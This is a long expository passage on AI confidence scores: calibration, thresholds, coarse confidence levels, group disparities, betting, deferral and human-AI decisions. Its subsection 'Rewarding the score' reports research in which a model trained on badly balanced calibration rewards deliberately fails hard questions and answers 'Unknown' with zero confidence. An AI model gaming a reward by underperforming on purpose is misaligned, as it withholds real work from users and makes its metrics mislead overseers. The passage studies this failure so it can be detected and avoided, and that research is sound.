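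The most confident answers were much less accurate on a harder task, which was to rate political claims on a six-level scale from their text alone. Jev was right on 50% of its 100 most confident ratings and 45% of its top 20. Always answering "false" would have been right 28.5% of the time, so the ranking was informative, but no confidence threshold could isolate a group of ratings that were 90% right. Brom and Weigang prove that no rule for accepting answers can be more accurate than the information in the input allows.

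Two changes did improve the top of the ranking. Averaging Jev's probabilities with those of the retrained Laya raised accuracy on the 100 most confident ratings to 67%. Asking only whether a claim was on the true or the false side of the scale raised it to between 95% and 97%. The first change added evidence and the second made the question easier, neither of which a new threshold can do. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that, on factual questions, only more knowledge will remove the errors a model makes with real confidence, which they call "honest mistakes". They also cite a study in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule violations, but this didn't carry over to factual errors.

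The problem is worse when the most confident answers are less accurate than those just below them, as in the inverted system. Comparing the accuracy of the top two levels reveals this. Brom and Weigang describe another check, which uses the same labelled cases to compare two ways of searching for a threshold. One, like the search in Learn then Test, stops at the first failure, while the other takes the lowest threshold that passes anywhere. If the results differ, some threshold failed and a laxer one passed, so accuracy may be flat or falling near the top. Chance can also make the results differ. Most disagreements in the audit were harmless, but those in which the laxer threshold released far more answers were dangerous.

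### Topics on different scales

A confidence score can rank answers correctly within every topic but incorrectly overall. Suppose a system answers 500 questions on each of two topics, 250 at each of two confidence levels. The last column uses a penalty of 2 points per error.

| Topic | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | +100 |
| A | 70% | 60% | −50 |
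| B | 99% | 50% | −125 |
| B | 95% | 30% | −275 |

Within each topic, the more confident answers are more accurate. But the system is far more overconfident about topic B, so all of B's answers rank above all of A's. A user who releases the more confident half therefore releases every answer on topic B and none on topic A. Only 40% of the released answers are right, compared with 70% of the withheld ones. A random half would be right 55% of the time. The AUROC is 0.62 within topic A and 0.60 within topic B, but 0.40 for both together, which is worse than chance.

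Here, any single threshold applied to both topics loses points if it releases any answers. A user who knows the topics can set a separate threshold for each, release only topic A's answers at 90%, and earn 100 points. Recalibrating each topic separately would achieve the same result. Recalibrating both together with isotonic regression would merge all four levels into one at 55%, which is the same as the flat system.

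Calibration is therefore useful even to someone who only wants a ranking. If the scores are calibrated within every topic, answers scored 80% are right about 80% of the time in each, so the topics can share one threshold. Strictly, a shared threshold only requires that answers with the same score are equally accurate in every topic and that accuracy rises with the score, even if the scores don't match the actual accuracy.

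Good overall calibration is no evidence that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy for every type of request. After temperature scaling, the original Laya had an ECE of 4.5 points on the Portuguese requests overall, but 31.2 points on requests about dates and times. The median across types was 14.2 points. Small samples inflate ECE, and ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error, so these figures don't prove that the order was wrong across types. But they are a good reason to plot accuracy against confidence for each type and check whether the curves coincide.

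### Abstention and unequal accuracy

The groups may also be groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five image and text datasets that contain misleading shortcuts. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

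Average accuracy rose with the confidence threshold on all five datasets, but the least accurate group often gained little. When a classifier of sentence pairs answered only the more confident half of its cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, so more confident answers in that group were more likely to be wrong.

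Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the confidence score if an answer is right and the negative of that score if it is wrong. A threshold removes answers with margins close to zero. If a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve, raising the threshold improves accuracy when more than half of the group's answers are right and worsens it when fewer than half are. For example, with a standard deviation of 1, a group centred at a margin of 1 has 84% accuracy without a threshold and 96% with a threshold of 1. The same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32% for a group centred at −0.25.

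They also compared each classifier with a reference that released the same numbers of right and wrong answers, chosen at random without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse than this reference on the worst group. The way to check for this problem is to plot accuracy against coverage for every group, because average accuracy alone would not show it.

Jones and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training the classifiers to minimise error on the worst-performing group instead of average error. Raising the threshold then helped all groups, although small gaps to the reference remained on two datasets. This training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and developers often don't have that information.

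Separate thresholds avoid retraining but need labelled cases from every group. Brom and Weigang chose a threshold on English requests to keep Jev's accuracy at 95% or more. When they applied it to 51 other language versions, only 8 met that target. Jev's ECE was at most 3 points in all 51, but its accuracy in English was only 1.2 points above the target, so a small drop was enough to miss it.

For the original Laya, the English threshold met the target in one of the 51 versions. Choosing a threshold in each language with Learn then Test raised that to 35, but the median number of answers released was 45 in 1,000. Part of the improvement comes from withholding answers, because Brom and Weigang count a threshold that releases nothing as having met the target. Separate thresholds for 59 predicted intents did poorly, with only about 17 labelled cases per intent. A cautious rule released no answers,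 and a less cautious one often missed its target.

### Unfamiliar questions

A model can rank its answers only by what it can detect in itself, and on unfamiliar questions it may not be able to detect whether it is right. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from training. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04, while the trained predictions reached 0.73. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later predictions came from a small predictor attached to the network.

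The more interesting result is what the models had learned. Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the right option. They compared this with consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. A model that gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

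On arithmetic test questions, which were close to the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics that were new to the predictor, such as ophthalmology, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to tracking consistency. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

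Consistency is still a decent score, and a threshold on it works as long as consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones. The problem arises when a model has learned a common mistake, like the students who were sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, leaving no internal sign of the error. They studied only small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger models that work through a problem may detect more of their mistakes.

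Brom and Weigang searched for spelling mistakes that would change the retrained Laya's decisions, and found that a single one was enough in 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. One misspelled letter in a question about cat groomers made it choose "play game" with a confidence of 0.92.

Calibration error may not show that the ranking has deteriorated. Brom and Weigang cite a study of Indonesian regional languages by Fadli and colleagues, in which Jev became worse at ranking its own errors although its calibration error didn't grow. The direct test is to label a sample of the new material and compare accuracy across confidence levels, starting with the questions least like the old ones. If confidence tracks only consistency, it should help to train the predictor on questions from the new area, or to use a source outside the model, such as a search or a second model with different training. For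 spelling mistakes, Brom and Weigang added noisy text to Laya's training data, which recovered about half of the accuracy lost in Portuguese.

### Too few levels

Ties restrict where a user can put the threshold, even though they don't put answers in the wrong order. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all questions. A threshold of 100 would therefore withhold almost a third of its answers for almost no gain in accuracy.

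Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. With so many ties and so little difference in accuracy, the AUROC on a single set of questions couldn't exceed about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three sets, but averaging seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, verbal confidence had a median of six usable levels across 25 model-dataset combinations. The most common level typically held 58% of the cases. A user who wants to release the most confident 30% of answers then has to pick them at random from a much larger group of tied answers. Recalibration can't separate these answers because it gives tied answers the same new score.

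Asking for finer numbers doesn't help either. Asking for three decimals made the ranking worse in all six combinations tested, apparently because the extra digits were noise. Coarser scales have had mixed results. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than one from 0 to 100. But in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), scores on a scale from 0 to 9 bunched even more and ranked answers about as well as before. On one dataset the model used only seven of the ten values, mostly 8 and 9.

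The ranking can also depend on how the user asks for confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) elicited verbal confidence in three formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, 87% of the scores were 90 or higher. The correlations between formats were all well below 0.6, and one was slightly negative. If two wordings of the same request produce unrelated rankings, at least one is a poor guide to accuracy.

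Counting the confidence levels a model uses and the share of answers at the most common one requires no labels, so it is an easy first test. But it gives little information about how well the levels rank the answers. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared three small models on scoring educational assessments. Gemini Lite used three confidence values and separated right from wrong scores with an AUROC of 0.68. GPT Nano used 36 values and reached 0.76. Claude Haiku did best, at 0.86, on a coarser scale than GPT Nano's.

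A repair that takes more computation is to ask the model several questions about each case and combine the answers. In *The Score Granularity Gap*, using ten sub-questions raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228 and cut the largest group of tied cases to 3% of the total. But this takes ten calls, and it improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 combinations, while asking ten paraphrases of the original question improved it in 9. The gains were mostly for weak models, and some strong models got worse, so a user with an accurate model may be better off accepting the coarse scale.

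### Rewarding the score

A score that predicts accuracy may stop doing so once training rewards the score itself. Rewarding confidence is attractive because it needs no answer key, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reported that it improved models' reasoning with no outside supervision. A derivation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that such rewards make a model more likely to produce the outputs it was already confident about.

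An invented example shows why this can both help and harm. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each round of training squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A 60% preference becomes 96% after three rounds. The model's accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 96% if the preferred answer is right and falls from 40% to 4% if it is wrong, with the same increase in confidence either way. A weaker preference of 55% reaches 83% after three rounds. After two more rounds, both preferences are above 99%, so the score barely distinguishes the one that started stronger from the one that started weaker.

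*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for rewarding a model's confidence to be useful in training. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. Even then, according to the survey, optimisation can make confidence "increasingly detached from correctness". Developers can detect this by tracking accuracy at each confidence level on labelled questions during training. The obvious fix is to keep a reward for correctness alongside the one for confidence.

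That combination can fail too if the two rewards are badly balanced. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied rewards that depend on both the answer and the confidence $c$ stated with it. One family gives $1 - k(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-kc^2$ for a wrong one, so $k$ sets the weight of the calibration penalty. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right and states it honestly earns, on average,

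$$p - k\,p\,(1-p).$$

The model can also give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. With $k = 1$, an honest attempt scores $p^2$ on average, so trying is better whenever $p > 0$. With $k = 2$, an honest attempt scores $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model does better by failing hard questions on purpose. If the reward is the calibration penalty alone, deliberate failure is never worse than an honest attempt.

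Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with these rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions about several source texts, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and calibration, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and calibration, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
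| Calibration only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k = 2$, the model lost more than half its accuracy on the hard questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones, as the formula predicts. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, so models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. Tan and colleagues also observed models answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 by the end of training with this kind of reward.

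In this failure, the score still matches the answers because the model has changed its answers to fit the score. A wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it ranks below every answer with a higher score. ECE and AUROC could therefore both look excellent while the model becomes useless. Comparing the model's overall accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness reveals the problem.

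The safe reward with $k = 1$ turns out to be an average over thresholds. Take the scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with its penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, and suppose that a model that states confidence $c$ counts as answering at every threshold $t$ below $c$ and as abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging its points over all thresholds, with weight $2(1-t)$ on each, gives

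$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

for a right and a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues prove that no reward built this way makes a deliberate error profitable, whatever non-negative weights the developer gives to the thresholds. A developer who expects users to need high thresholds can therefore put more weight there without reopening the loophole.

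## Decisions that need the size of the probability

Even a correct ranking of answers by certainty is not enough for some decisions. Someone deciding how much money to stake on an answer, or whether to trust ten uncertain steps in a row, needs to know how likely each answer or step is to be right. The theory of rational choice shows fairly precisely when a ranking is not enough.

### Orderings and reference events

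If someone offers you a dollar for a right answer and lets you submit one of two candidates, you should submit the one you think is more likely to be right, no matter how much more likely it is. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, turned this into the postulate that a person who would rather stake a dollar on one event than on another should make the same choice for a penny. Savage then used such choices to define "more probable" without any numbers.

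Abstaining is different because its value doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Under the usual rule, a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses two, and abstaining scores zero. Answering therefore breaks even on average when the answer has a two-thirds chance of being right, the same as the chance that a die shows 4 or less. A user should release an answer if it is at least that likely to be right.

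The die roll is a reference event, meaning an event whose chance is known. A ranking of 1,000 answers doesn't include the die roll, so it isn't enough to make the choice. The threshold is fixed once someone works out where the die roll belongs in the graded system's ranking, which is between the answers at 95% confidence (75% right) and those at 90% (60% right).

An ordering can give numerical probabilities if it includes enough reference events with known probabilities. For example, three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely sequences. If an answer is more probable than getting one of any five chosen sequences but less probable than getting one of any six, its probability is between 62.5% and 75%. Ten tosses would narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point.

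Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, traces this method to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1935 derived exact probabilities from an ordering by adding an unlimited supply of propositions that the person judges equally likely. Savage suggested coin tosses for this purpose, and Morris DeGroot assumed a random number with a uniform distribution. Savage's own postulate requires only that, with enough tosses, every sequence is so improbable that adding it to the less probable of two events wouldn't reverse their order, so the coin doesn't have to be fair.

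De Finetti later tried to do without reference events. In 1949 he conjectured that an ordering of finitely many events always fits some set of probabilities if it follows a few sensible rules. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists them:

- A certain event is more probable than an impossible one.
- No event is less probable than an impossible one.
- If X is at least as probable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as probable as Z.
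- Any two events can be compared.
- Adding the same outcome to two events that both exclude it doesn't change their order.

In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved the conjecture false. Suppose that exactly one of five outcomes, *a* to *e*, will happen. They found an ordering that obeys all the rules and includes these four judgements:

| More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|
| *d* | *a* or *c* |
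| *b* or *c* | *a* or *d* |
| *a* or *e* | *c* or *d* |
| *a*, *c* or *d* | *b* or *e* |

If probabilities fitted this ordering, the left column would have a higher total than the right. But both columns add up to 2*a* + *b* + 2*c* + 2*d* + *e*, so no probabilities fit. Snow makes a similar argument using bets. If each event in the table pays a dollar when it happens, this person prefers the left-hand bet in every row. Yet each column pays a total of two dollars if the outcome is *a*, *c* or *d* and one dollar if it is *b* or *e*. In 1964, Dana Scott replaced de Finetti's rules with a stronger set that excludes such cases. Kraft and colleagues showed that adding reference events also solves the problem.

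A ranking of separate answers, like the graded system's, avoids this problem because it doesn't compare combinations of events. But many different sets of probabilities fit such a ranking, so you can't locate the threshold from the order alone.

### Stakes that vary

A single threshold works only if every error loses the same number of points, $c$. If $c$ varies, the user needs a threshold for each value. The thresholds for the graded system are as follows.

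| Points lost per error ($c$) | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | 70% |
| 0.43 to 0.82 | 80% |
| 0.82 to 1.5 | 90% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 95% |
| 3 to 9 | 99% |
| Above 9 | Release nothing |

You can also use this table to work out accuracy from the thresholds. Answers at 95% confidence stop being worth releasing when an error loses more than three points, so their accuracy is 3/(1 + 3) = 75%. Someone who knows the best threshold for every $c$ therefore knows the accuracy at every confidence level, which is the calibration curve.

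Using the same confidence threshold when the stakes differ can lose a lot of points. Suppose an error loses one point on half of the graded system's answers and four points on the other half, and both halves have the same mix of confidence levels. Separate thresholds of 90% and 99% earn 150 and 50 points respectively, or 200 in total. The best shared threshold, 95%, earns 155.

The main practical argument for calibration is that one recalibration can serve many users with different stakes, because each can treat the calibrated score as the true probability. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, explains on a statistics blog that someone who knows only the calibrated score can't do better than this, whatever the decision. Users of an uncalibrated score each have to find their own threshold.

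### How much to bet

A bettor has to choose an amount as well as a side. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. At even odds, someone who stakes a fraction $f$ of their wealth on each bet and wins with probability $p$ has a long-run growth rate of

$$g(f) = p\,\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest at $f = 2p - 1$. With a true chance of 60%, the best stake is 20% of wealth, which makes wealth grow by about 2% a round.

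The graded system's answers at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time. A bettor who believed the 90% would stake 80% of their wealth each round, and their wealth would shrink by about 25% a round. After six wins and four losses, $100 would become $5, compared with $122 for the bettor who stakes 20%. The larger stake still has a positive expected value, a gain of 16% a round, because a few very lucky runs pay enormous amounts, but almost everyone who keeps betting this way is ruined.

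Much smaller errors matter too. A bettor who thinks the 60% chance is 70% stakes 40% of their wealth each round, and their wealth slowly shrinks. Underestimating the chance is safer. Someone who believes it is 55% stakes 10%, and their wealth still grows by 1.5% a round, while someone who believes it is 50% doesn't bet at all. Cautious gamblers often stake half of what Kelly's formula recommends, but half of the 80% stake is 40%, which is still too much here.

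At even odds, the right stakes for the graded system's top three levels are 80%, 50% and 20%, while the stated confidence implies 98%, 90% and 80%. Both sets of stakes fall in the same order. At the two lowest levels, the answers are wrong more often than right, so the bettor should bet against them or not bet at all. Recalculating all the stakes requires the whole calibration curve.

### Chains of steps

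Many tasks succeed only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the task's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, so small differences in the chance of each step become a large difference in the chance of the whole task.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that ten steps all succeed | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps |
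| 95% | 60% | 13 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps |
| 75% | 6% | 2 steps |

A user who believed the graded system's 95% would expect a ten-step chain to succeed 60% of the time. Since the answers given 95% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the chain would succeed about 6% of the time.

A ranking of single steps isn't enough to rank chains of steps either. One chain might have two answers at 99% and 80% confidence, and another might have two answers at 90%. Multiplying the stated figures gives 79% for the first chain and 81% for the second, which favours the second. But the actual chances are 90% × 45% = 41% for the first and 60% × 60% = 36% for the second, so the first chain is better.

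The ordering is still enough to decide which step to check. If a person has time to verify and correct only one step, choosing the least reliable one raises the chance of success the most.

Good probabilities for single steps aren't enough to determine how often a whole chain succeeds, because steps can share a cause of failure. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if all ten always fail together. Anyone who relies on a long chain should therefore also measure how often the whole chain succeeds.

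### Combining sources

Suppose several sources answer a yes-or-no question that was a toss-up beforehand, and their errors are independent. The way to combine them is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, counting "yes" as positive and "no" as negative:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \sum_{\text{says yes}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{says no}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

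A source that is right 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. One 90% source therefore narrowly outweighs five 60% sources that disagree with it, because their log-odds add up to 2.03, but it would not outweigh six.

Now suppose that the first source claims to be right 90% of the time but is right only 75% of the time. Its true log-odds are 1.10, and the three 60% sources total 1.22, so they should outweigh it. Someone who believed the claim would side with the first source and expect to be right 73% of the time, but would actually be right 47% of the time. The first source is still the most reliable of the four, so the ranking is correct, but a ranking doesn't show how many weaker sources it takes to outweigh a stronger one.

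Adding up raw confidence, a common shortcut, gives weaker sources too much weight. A 60% source gets two thirds of the weight of a 90% source, although its log-odds are less than a fifth as large. In the audit of deliberating agents by Jiang and colleagues, a vote weighted by raw confidence picked a correct proposal 50.1% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a simple majority. Better weights might not have helped much there, because the agents were copies of one model and their errors were unlikely to be independent.

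### Handing a case to someone else

So far, abstaining has usually had the same value in every case. When the system hands a case to another model or a person, the value depends on how well they would handle it. Suppose the graded system can pass questions to a specialist with these invented accuracies.

| Stated confidence | System's accuracy | Specialist's accuracy | Extra right answers from handing over all 200 |
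|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 92% | 4 |
| 95% | 75% | 90% | 30 |
| 90% | 60% | 85% | 50 |
| 80% | 45% | 50% | 10 |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

If the specialist has time for 400 questions, handing over the questions at 95% and 90% confidence would add 80 right answers. Handing over the 400 with the lowest confidence would add only 10, because those questions are hard for the specialist too.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for cascades, in which a small model answers easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. It proves that the best rule passes on a case if the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for using the second model. The first model's confidence is enough if the second model's advantage is always larger on cases where the first is less confident,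 for example when the second model is equally reliable on every case. Chow's rule for rejecting images covers the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right.

Their experiments show three ways in which the first model's confidence can fail as a guide:

- The second model is a specialist. A small network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories could pass photographs to a larger one trained mainly on dogs. Low confidence sent the larger network many photographs of other things, which it classified badly.
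- The correct answers are noisy. When some categories in the training data had random labels, the first model passed on many cases that the second couldn't get right either.
- The population changes. Both models had seen few training examples of some categories, which were more common in the test. The larger model coped better with them, but the smaller model's confidence didn't reflect this.

When the second model was a generalist trained on all the images, its advantage was more uniform, and confidence alone did nearly as well as any other rule.

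Comparing both models' confidence helped with the dog specialist, but it requires running the second model on every case, and a cascade is meant to avoid that computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small extra network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's output. This improved accuracy in all three settings, particularly when the cascade sent few cases to the second model. However, the extra network sometimes overfitted its training data, and it can't help if the first model's output contains no information about where the second model does well.

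A threshold on a good estimate of the advantage works the same way as a threshold on confidence. The ordering is again enough, provided it ranks cases by advantage rather than by doubt.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, distinguishes deferring to an expert, where researchers usually model how well the expert does, from falling back on a default such as a popularity ranking. Under the theorem, accuracy on the remaining cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the cases in any band of scores are no more accurate than those above it. This condition is useful to check, but it doesn't cover the cases that the system gives up. In the example above, handing over the least confident 400 questions raises the system's accuracy on the questions it still answers from 60% to 75%, but adds only 10 right answers overall.

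### People with information of their own

The argument that calibration serves every user assumes that the user knows nothing but the score. Hullman points out that people often want a human expert involved because the expert may have information beyond the score, and that otherwise they could automate the decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible person with such information to worse decisions than the score and that information together allow.

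In an invented example, an AI system gives each of 400 patients either a 40% or a 60% chance of benefiting from a treatment. The doctor has also talked to each patient and formed an impression that the AI lacks. There are 100 patients for each combination of AI probability and doctor's impression, and the table shows how many in each group would benefit.

| AI's score | Doctor less confident | Doctor more confident | All patients |
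|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The AI's score is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 55% of the patients in the "more confident" column would benefit, compared with 45% in the other. If the doctor should treat anyone who is more likely than not to benefit, the best policy is to treat the 70% and 80% groups, which is the right decision for 300 of the 400 patients.

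But among patients the doctor is more confident about, this means treating those with the lower AI score and not those with the higher one. A doctor who takes a higher score as a stronger reason to treat would never do that. Such a doctor does best by treating everyone except the patients with a score of 40% whom the doctor is less confident about, which gives the right decision for 280 patients.

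The remedy is a condition on order, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call human-alignment. It requires that the chance of a good outcome never falls when the AI's score or the person's confidence rises and the other does not fall. Some policy that gives more weight to higher scores is then optimal. Calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's confidence is enough to achieve human-alignment. In the example, the AI would show 10% or 80% for patients in the "less confident" column and 70% or 40% for the others, so a threshold of 50% would give all 300 right decisions. The drawback is that the AI needs the doctor's confidence level before it can show a score.

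They also analysed existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and strangers' incomes before and after seeing an AI's confidence. People with the AI's help separated the two possible outcomes better than the AI alone only for the cities, where alignment was nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. Alignment was worst for incomes, yet people with AI help almost equalled the AI on that task (AUROC of 79.9% against 80.0%). They fell further short for paintings (82.0% against 86.7%), where alignment was much better. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez caution that comparing different tasks can't show that better alignment would improve decisions on any one of them.

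### Experiments on alignment

In a follow-up experiment that kept the task the same, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. Three of the groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw.

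When participants' first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best one more often in the two better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. Alignment may not explain all of this large difference, because the AI also disagreed with first guesses more often in those groups, which gave it more chances to correct them.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's scores recalibrated for each level of human confidence. The recalibration reduced the largest violation of alignment from 20 to 12 percentage points, but participants made the best final guess only about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from a more thorough realignment.

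Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that under perfect alignment the best policy is a threshold on the AI's score for each level of the person's confidence. With four levels of human confidence and 13 AI scores, a person would have to learn four thresholds instead of the right decision for each of 52 combinations.

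They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds made fewer serious mistakes while learning than one that learned every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where a higher AI score often didn't mean a higher chance of a high income. Because the tests used algorithms, the results don't show how quickly people would learn. The algorithms also saw the outcome after every decision, whereas a bank finds out whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan.

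### How people read the numbers

People weigh an AI's advice against their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced their odds of switching to a conflicting one by 42%. One more point of confidence would thus lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate.

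The size of the displayed number can affect people's decisions even when the ordering stays the same. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people made more accurate final decisions when the AI overstated its confidence. Prospect theory holds that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In the paper's own experiment, adjusting a calibrated model's scores to correct for this improved people's decisions. A developer who wants people to act on a 90% chance may therefore need to test which displayed number makes them do so.
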